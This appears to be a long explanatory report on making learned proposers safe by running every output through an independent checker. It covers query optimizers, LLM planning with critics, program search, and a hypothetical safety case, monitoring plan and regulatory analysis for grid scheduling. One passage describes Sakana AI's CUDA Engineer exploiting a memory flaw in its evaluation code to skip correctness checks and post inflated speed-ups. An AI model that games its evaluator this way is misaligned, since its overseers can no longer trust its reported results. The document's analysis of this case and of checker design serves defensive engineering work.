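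Anything a proof doesn't cover can still fail. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* reports two bugs in lean-zip, a verified compression library. One was in the code that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified. It read a size from the untrusted file and reserved that much memory without checking it. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. The Iberian blackout had a similar cause, because the operator's schedule assumed a service that the power stations were not reliably providing.

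### Suggestions that can cost only time

A database query determines the answer but leaves open how to find it. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers and a million orders, and a manager asks for all orders from Lyon, where 50 of the customers live. The database can first find those 50 customers and look up their orders in an index, reading about 5,000 orders. Or it can read all one million orders and keep the ones that match. Both plans return the same orders, but the second reads 200 times as many.

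Databases choose between plans by estimating their cost, and the estimates can be badly wrong. Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2021), in *Bao: Making Learned Query Optimization Practical*, add a learned model that steers the existing planner:

1. The planner produces a plan under each of 48 combinations of settings, such as one that discourages a particular way of joining two tables.
2. A neural network predicts how long each plan would take.
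3. Bao usually runs the plan with the shortest prediction, but sometimes tries one that it is less sure about.
4. The measured running time becomes new training data.

The database's own planner generates all 48 candidate plans, so they are all valid and the worst the network can do is pick the slowest. The chosen plan therefore needs no separate check. A shield similarly restricts a robot to permitted actions. Marcus and colleagues report better total and worst-case running times on several workloads with many slow queries.

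Even when a bad plan wastes only time, the delay can matter. A plan that takes an hour instead of a second ties up memory and may miss a deadline. As on the grid, the remedy is a fixed time limit, after which the database starts the ordinary plan. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes a more cautious approach, which limits each suggestion to a single change in the planner's rules and tests it before use.

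The guarantee of identical answers also depends on the database having no bugs. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction*, compared optimized queries with versions the database could not optimize, and found 51 bugs in which optimization changed the result. A learned model may choose unusual plans, which run less-tested code.

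Another exception is a request for "any ten orders from Lyon". The language lets the database return whichever ten it finds first, so the plan determines which ones appear. If those ten customers receive a voucher, the planner has influenced who gets it. Asking for the ten oldest orders, with ties broken by order number, removes this influence.

### Language-model plans with a checker

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing a language model with external checking programs, called critics. The model suggests a complete plan, the critics test it and report any errors, and the model uses their report to try again. The system returns a plan only when every critic responsible for correctness has accepted it.

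Blocksworld, a standard test, shows how the critic works. Block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. The model proposes to pick up A and place it on B. The critic simulates the plan and stops at the first step, because C is still on top of A. Given this feedback, the model proposes to lift C, put it on the table, pick up A and place it on B, and the revised plan passes.

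In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-4. The tests with a checker used 50 problems of each type and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

| Type of problem | Valid plans, one attempt without a checker | Valid plans, with feedback from a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 82% |
| Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane) | 14% | 70% |
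| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 10% |

The two columns show different kinds of failure. Without the checker, 66% of the Blocksworld plans were invalid, and a user would have learned this only by trying them. With the checker, the remaining 18% of problems ended without an answer, and a user can run a conventional planner on them instead.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, which was released in 2024 and is newer than GPT-4, solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems without a checker. Models have improved a great deal since. A better proposer needs fewer rounds of feedback. But if 97.8% of plans were valid, a warehouse that carried out 1,000 a day would still get about 22 invalid ones, and only a check would identify them.

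The checker has to be sound for this to work. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that performance improved greatly with a sound external checker and collapsed when the language model criticized its own answers. Asking the model again without explaining what was wrong kept most of the gain, so the benefit came mainly from rejecting bad answers and less from the explanations. This is encouraging for grid operators, because a solver that finds a set of fixed decisions infeasible often gives little information about which one was at fault.

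### Program search and a score with a hole in it

In program search, a language model writes many programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model builds on the best ones to write more. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024) describes FunSearch, a system that used this method to look for large cap sets. A cap set in eight dimensions is a collection of lists of eight digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists lie on a line. FunSearch found one with 512 lists. The previous record was 496.

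This score is hard to cheat because the checker tests every possible violation, however strange the program that produced the set. Any two lists determine the only third list that could complete a line with them, so the checker needs to go through 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is never in the set.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, searched for faster versions of programs that run on graphics processors. It scored each new program on speed and checked its output against that of a trusted program. Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users who ran the programs found that one of the most impressive was slower than the original. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let programs avoid the correctness check. Apparently,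 the evaluation ran the trusted program first and left its answer in memory, where a new program could retrieve it instead of computing its own.

The search generated many variants and kept whichever scored best, which favored programs that skipped the calculation because they ran very fast. A solver that minimizes cost exploits a missing grid constraint in the same way. Sakana AI could have prevented this particular exploit by running the new program first, in clean memory and on fresh inputs. The evaluation code was part of the trusted base, although its designers probably thought of it as a measuring tool.

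### Evidence for a claim, or an action to carry out

A proof is evidence for a claim fixed in advance, and any proof the checkers accept establishes that claim equally well. Rubinstein also checked a shorter version of the Riemann proof, posted on 25 November, which has about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. The shorter version is more useful to mathematicians who want to understand the argument, but both versions prove the same theorem.

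People carry out schedules, so two schedules that satisfy every constraint can still burn different fuel, wear out different machines and, as the PJM case showed, lead to very different payments. Query plans are an intermediate case, because the database carries them out but the query determines the result.

Part of the grid problem resembles theorem proving. "No feasible schedule costs less than $2,200" is a mathematical claim, and any valid set of dual prices that gives a lower bound of at least $2,200 proves it. The proposer's choice matters only for the schedule.

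| Task | What people must specify | Time available | Cost of a rejection | What the choice among accepted answers changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | One line plus library definitions for the Riemann hypothesis; thousands of lines for some others | Usually unlimited | More computing; the problem stays open | Only length and readability |
| Proof about existing software | A short property per test, plus a model of the processor; about 26,000 lines for Signal | Days or weeks before a release | The software stays unproved | Nothing, if the program is unchanged |
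| Database query | The query itself, usually a few lines | Often less than a second | Stop the slow plan and run the ordinary one | Running time, and sometimes which rows appear |
| Language-model plan | The effects of each action and the goal | Depends on the task | Another attempt, or a conventional planner | Anything that the goal leaves out, such as cost |
| Program search | A score and the code that measures it | Hours or days | One discarded program out of thousands | Behaviour on cases that the score did not test |
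| Grid schedule in a market | Equations, plus data on every plant and line that change daily | Minutes to a few hours | A full solve, which may be late | Which plants run, prices and payments |

The grid has the hardest combination of these problems. Its equations are shorter than the Signal specification, but the numbers in them describe physical equipment and go out of date, so nobody can vet them just once, as mathematicians vetted Mathlib's statement. A rejection also causes much more trouble on the grid, because an operator needs some schedule by the afternoon, while a mathematician whose proof fails can work on it for another year.

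Operators could still copy the Lean community's method of comparing statements. Before the proposer runs, a separate program would export the day's constraints directly from the operator's database and store them. After the solve, another program would compare the stored constraints with the problem the solver received and list every difference, such as a deleted line limit or a fixed generator, whether intended or accidental. The operator could also have two teams independently write the final feasibility checker in different programming languages, and accept a schedule only if both versions pass it.

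Even with more checkers, market participants would still care which schedule is chosen. That would change only if the request specified more completely which schedule is wanted, as in the example of the ten oldest orders from Lyon. A published tie-breaking rule does this only for schedules of exactly equal cost.

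## Making the safety argument and monitoring the system in service

Before a learned proposer goes into service, its designers have to convince managers, regulators and power station owners that the system is safe. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and lists its assumptions. A reader who disagrees can then point to the exact line they doubt.

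### An example for a learned warm start

Take a day-ahead unit commitment system in which a trained model supplies only a starting schedule. The top claim could be:

*Whatever the learned model proposes, every schedule that reaches the power stations satisfies all the constraints in that day's approved grid model, and arrives before the deadline.*

The table lists what has to be true for this claim to hold and for the schedule to work on the real grid. "Proved" means a mathematical argument covers every possible schedule, and "tested" means the statement held in the cases somebody tried. "Assumed" means the operator relies on the statement without proof or testing.

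| What has to be true | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule that the final checker accepts satisfies every constraint the checker was given | Proof about a short program that compares schedules with limits | Proved |
| The computer runs that program as written | Two versions by separate teams give the same verdict each day | Tested; hardware and operating system assumed |
| Only a schedule that has passed can reach the power stations | Review of accounts and network connections; attempts to send an unchecked schedule | Tested |
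| The proposer cannot change the constraints or data | Comparison of the checker's input with a copy saved before the proposer ran | Tested every day |
| The solver finishes in time without a proposal | Timed runs on the hardest past days | Tested |
| If that solve is late too, the emergency procedure produces a schedule that passes | Drills | Tested |
| Forecast errors stay within the reserve | Record of past errors | Tested; assumed for weather unlike any on record |
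| The plant and line data are right | Metered output, inspections | Partly tested, otherwise assumed |
| The constraints leave out nothing dangerous | Alternating-current simulation of finished schedules; near misses | Partly tested, otherwise assumed |

Only the first row has a proof. The trusted base includes the final checker, the connection to the power stations, the data, the rules and the fallback. The solver is part of it only as the fallback, because a separate program tests every schedule the solver returns. The learned model's accuracy does not appear in any row.

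Each assumption should come with an observation that would refute it and the name of someone who will look for it. For example, if the data list unit A at 80 MW, that figure is refuted the first time A is instructed to produce 80 MW and its meter stays at 70. The Spanish operator assumed that every plant complied with the voltage rules. If it had written that assumption down in this form, someone would have checked the plants' records before the Iberian blackout.

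Cost needs a separate claim, such as "the schedule costs at most 0.1% more than the minimum". The evidence is the solver's lower bound on cost, and trust in that bound rests on software testing unless the operator repairs the bound or audits it with an exact solver.

### Replacing the model

The main practical benefit is easier maintenance, because an operator can retrain the model every week without repeating the safety argument. The top claim covers whatever the model proposes, so by the theorem of Wan and colleagues it already covers the retrained model. If safety depended on the model's accuracy instead, each retraining would leave the operator with test results for a model no longer in use.

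This only works if the new version connects to the rest of the system in the same way as the old one. Some changes that look like routine updates affect other rows of the argument:

| Change | What the operator has to redo |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or a different kind of model with the same inputs, outputs and cut-off time | Performance tests only |
| A larger model that shares computers with the solver | Timing of the fallback |
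| Fixing decisions instead of suggesting a start | The cost claim, which now needs a lower bound from the original problem; also the timing, because some problems will become infeasible |
| A new solver version or new settings | Timing of the fallback and the evidence for the cost claim |
| A new plant, line rating or market rule | Review of the data and constraints |
| Feeding the model's demand forecast to the checker | The whole argument, because the model joins the trusted base |

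The performance tests cover speed, the fallback rate, cost and payments. For speed, the slowest runs matter more than the average. Cost and payments need separate tests because a schedule that costs only 0.01% more can result in very different payments to companies. The operator should set the pass marks before seeing any results, since it is tempting to relax them for a model that took months to build.

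Running both versions on the same past days makes a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose that in 500 replayed days the old version needed the fallback on 10 and the new one on 18, with 6 days in common. Those 6 days don't help show which version is better. Of the other 16 days, the new version alone needed the fallback on 12 and the old version alone on 4. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 4% of the time, so the operator has some reason to hold it back. The same totals of 18 and 10 would be weaker evidence if the versions had been run on different days.

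### Replay, parallel running and limited use

A new version should gain authority in steps. *ADMITBench*, a framework for judging industrial advice from language models, defines three levels. At the advisory level, as Misra and colleagues describe it, a model may explain and recommend but not issue instructions. At the supervised level, it may propose limited actions for a person to approve. At the constrained autonomous level, it may propose actions within a fixed operating range, with the safety checks still binding. A warm start needs slightly different steps because the proposal goes to the solver without a person approving it.

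The operator replays past days by running the model on several years of stored cases, including the hardest ones but excluding days used for training. The model must be given only the forecasts and offers that existed at the time. If the database has since overwritten the forecasts with measured demand, the model will look better than it is.

During **parallel running**, the model makes a proposal from live data each day and a second copy of the solver uses it, while the market uses the ordinary schedule. This stage exposes problems that don't appear in stored data, such as a weather file that arrives ten minutes late or a plant whose name has changed.

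**Limited use.** A market has one schedule for everyone, so the operator can't try the system on a small share of participants. It has to limit the trial to certain types of run or certain days. It could begin with the later reliability runs, which affect less money than the day-ahead auction, and then move to auctions on selected days. The days should be chosen at random, because staff would probably pick easy ones. Today's schedule also determines which plants are already running tomorrow, so it is better to select whole weeks than single days.

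In full use, the proposer takes part in every run, but the fallback must still start early enough to meet the deadline. Some effects appear only at this stage. Companies may adapt their offers to the model, and new training data will contain schedules the model influenced.

The operator should keep the previous version installed so that staff can return to it at once. Returning to it or switching the proposer off needs no new safety review.

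### What to record

A later investigator should be able to establish what the model proposed, what the solver did with it and why the final schedule went out. For every run, that requires:

- the proposal, the model's version and its random seed;
- a fixed copy of the forecasts, offers, plant data and constraints;
- the solver's version and settings, and whether it accepted, repaired or discarded the starting schedule;
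- the incumbent's cost, the lower bound and the gap, with the times at which they changed;
- every constraint that a rejected schedule broke, and the reason for any fallback;
- the schedule that went to the power stations, with prices and payments.

Misra and colleagues ask for much the same in their "action record", which also includes the model's stated confidence and the limits of its authority. They recommend reporting both the first failed check and the complete set, because one proposal can have several unrelated defects. The first release of their software does not store random seeds, so a user who samples from a language model has to save them separately.

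Storage is not an obstacle, since the 3,672 on-off decisions in an EPRI schedule take up 459 bytes and MISO was already saving terabytes of solver data a year.

The operator can measure how the proposals affect costs and payments by solving a random sample of days again without them. If an unaided solve already runs in parallel as the fallback, the operator can let it finish on those days instead. Suppose the operator samples one day in five, or 73 days a year, and the difference in one company's daily profit with and without the proposals has a standard deviation of $10,000. The average difference then has a standard error of about $1,200, so the operator could detect a steady gain of $3,000 a day but not one of $1,000.

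Fallbacks are a useful early warning. If a model normally needs the fallback on 2% of days, three or more fallbacks in a 30-day month should happen by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. An alarm set at three would rarely go off without cause, but it would miss many real problems. If the fallback rate rose to 10% of days, the alarm would sound in only 59% of months, so a slow decline could take a few months to show up.

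A month without rejections can mean that the model is good or that someone has disconnected the check. To tell the two apart, a program can run a copy of the checker each day on a schedule with a known fault and confirm that the copy rejects it.

### What a year without failures shows

Suppose the system runs once a day for a year and never sends out an unsafe schedule. If each day had the same independent probability p of failure, the chance of a clean year would be (1 − p)³⁶⁵. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this equal to 0.05:

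p = 1 − 0.05^(1/365) ≈ 0.0082.

A year without an unsafe schedule is still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.8%, or three unsafe schedules a year. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in 10,000 days, the operator would need about 30,000 days without one, or about 82 years.

Real days are not independent either, because a cold spell or a plant outage can last several days. If five consecutive days provide only as much evidence as one independent day, the year contains 73 trials and the bound rises to 4.0%. The bound is even higher for extremely cold days, which matter most. If the year has three of them, all without a failure, the failure rate on such days could still be as high as 63%.

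Retraining restarts the count of clean days. A model that the operator replaces every month never has more than about 30 days of history, and 30 clean days give a bound of 9.5%. An operator who relied on test history would have to choose between an up-to-date model and a well-tested one. The proof in the first row of the safety case applies even on the coldest day and to a model installed that morning, but it covers only that row. The other rows rest partly on tests of equipment, data and software that routine retraining doesn't change, so their test history can build up from one model to the next.

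Replays are useful for checking speed and cost, for which an operator can collect thousands of results in a week. They are less useful for checking the data and constraints, because a rule missing from the constraints is also missing from the replay.

### What aviation and grid regulators ask for

Aviation authorities have thought about learned components for longer than most grid operators. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, compare guidance from the European and US aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, with a joint industry standard that SAE and EUROCAE are still writing. They find a common pattern, in which an independently designed monitor stands between the learned component and the aircraft, hard limits apply, and a person supervises. They add sources from nuclear power and space and derive five requirements. Applied to the warm start, these become:

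1. *A validated reference decides.* The final checker and the conventional solver do this.
2. *An independent check covers every consequential action.* The final checker tests every schedule, including the fallback's.
3. *The system deals explicitly with uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs.* A poor start costs time and triggers the fallback, while reserves cover forecast errors.
4. *A person can override it.* Staff can switch the proposer off.
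5. *The developers document the whole life of the system.* The safety case, the version history and the logs would count.

A model's confidence in its own answer cannot satisfy either of the first two requirements, as Grosvenor and colleagues point out.

The abstract of the GURU paper overstates the case when it says that official guidance "now requires" this pattern, which GURU uses. By the paper's own account, its sources include concept papers, roadmaps, a proposed rule and an unfinished standard, and do not form a single certification regime. A grid designer can borrow the pattern but cannot cite a settled aviation rule that approves it. The paper also cites the US nuclear regulator's 2024 assessment, which lists the lack of a "test oracle" among the problems with AI, meaning that testers have no independent way to tell whether an answer is right. This is less of a problem in grid scheduling,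 where a program can at least check whether a schedule is feasible.

In North America, the reliability body NERC writes mandatory standards for grid operation. Its standard TOP-002 requires transmission operators to assess whether the next day's plan would exceed the system's operating limits, and TOP-001 requires an assessment of real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes. Both requirements apply no matter how the operator produced the schedule.

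### Is a proposer a "safety component" under EU law?

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions for this category. The system must be a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity". A learned warm start in a national grid operator's scheduling software probably meets the second and third conditions, so whether it falls into this category depends on whether it is a safety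 component.

Under the draft, a safety component is one that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, for example by detecting danger or limiting damage. This excludes systems that only improve performance, efficiency or cost. The European Union takes the same approach in the Digital Omnibus, where the provider's intended purpose determines whether a system has a safety function. A warm start is intended to save computing time, so by this test it is not a safety component.

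Purpose alone may not decide how the law treats the proposer, however. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the political agreement as exempting products that only optimise performance if their failure creates no health or safety risk. The safety case is useful legal evidence for meeting that condition, because it shows that even the worst possible proposal cannot put an unsafe schedule into effect. It would no longer show this if the proposer could bypass the check or delete line limits that nobody restored. It would also be weaker evidence if the operator could no longer meet the deadline without the proposer.

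The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support this reading, though not perfectly. A system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. The same reasoning fits a proposer whose output goes through a checker. But a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, while one that flags anomalies for a human operator to check is not. If a provider described a proposer as "supporting decisions on load distribution", it might be classed as high-risk.

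The legal category also differs from the trusted base. A demand forecast that is too low can let an unsafe schedule through, so the forecasting model belongs to the trusted base even though the Commission's example leaves it out of the high-risk category. The draft also excludes a forecast of grid imbalances, whose errors could affect grid stability, for lack of a direct link to harm. A designer who examined only the legally high-risk components would miss both. A neural network that serves as the solver's stability limit is more likely to count as high-risk, since its purpose is to prevent a dangerous state.

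A proposer limited to warm starts is therefore probably not a safety component. This is not certain, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change. Routine retraining would probably not count as a significant change, but moving from warm starts to fixed decisions might. A dated record of versions would help to settle whether a significant change had occurred.

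### What operators use in 2026

There appears to be no public account of an electricity market that uses a learned warm start in its daily auction. The closest case is the early version that Argonne reported testing at MISO. The safety case above therefore describes a hypothetical system.

Power companies do use learned models for other tasks. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents them as decision support that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists equipment inspection, power-cut modelling and customer service as uses in New York. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from optimising dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting.

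Learned forecasting is in service, while learned scheduling is mostly still in research papers. From the safety analysis alone, one would expect the reverse, because a checker can catch a bad schedule but not a bad forecast, which it uses as an input. But operators have worked with imperfect forecasts for decades and hold reserves for that reason.

Regulators are only beginning to find out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission issued an *Order Initiating Proceeding* on AI in utilities. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that electric, gas and water companies had 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies and procedures. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their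 AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. A learned proposer would qualify, whether or not a checker reviews its output. An ordinary optimization solver might also qualify if the definition is read literally. But the order is addressed to utilities, and the federal regulator oversees NYISO, which schedules the state's power stations. If NYISO adopted a learned warm start, the inventories would probably not include it.

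Many companies may find such an inventory easier to write than an account of a single decision. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not establish afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement, but a utility can easily test whether it applies. Someone outside the project can pick a past day at random and try to reproduce the checker's verdict from the stored files. The check is deterministic, so the verdict should match exactly. Rerunning the solver on a faster or slower computer may produce a different schedule if the run stops at a time limit, so the log has to contain the original schedule.
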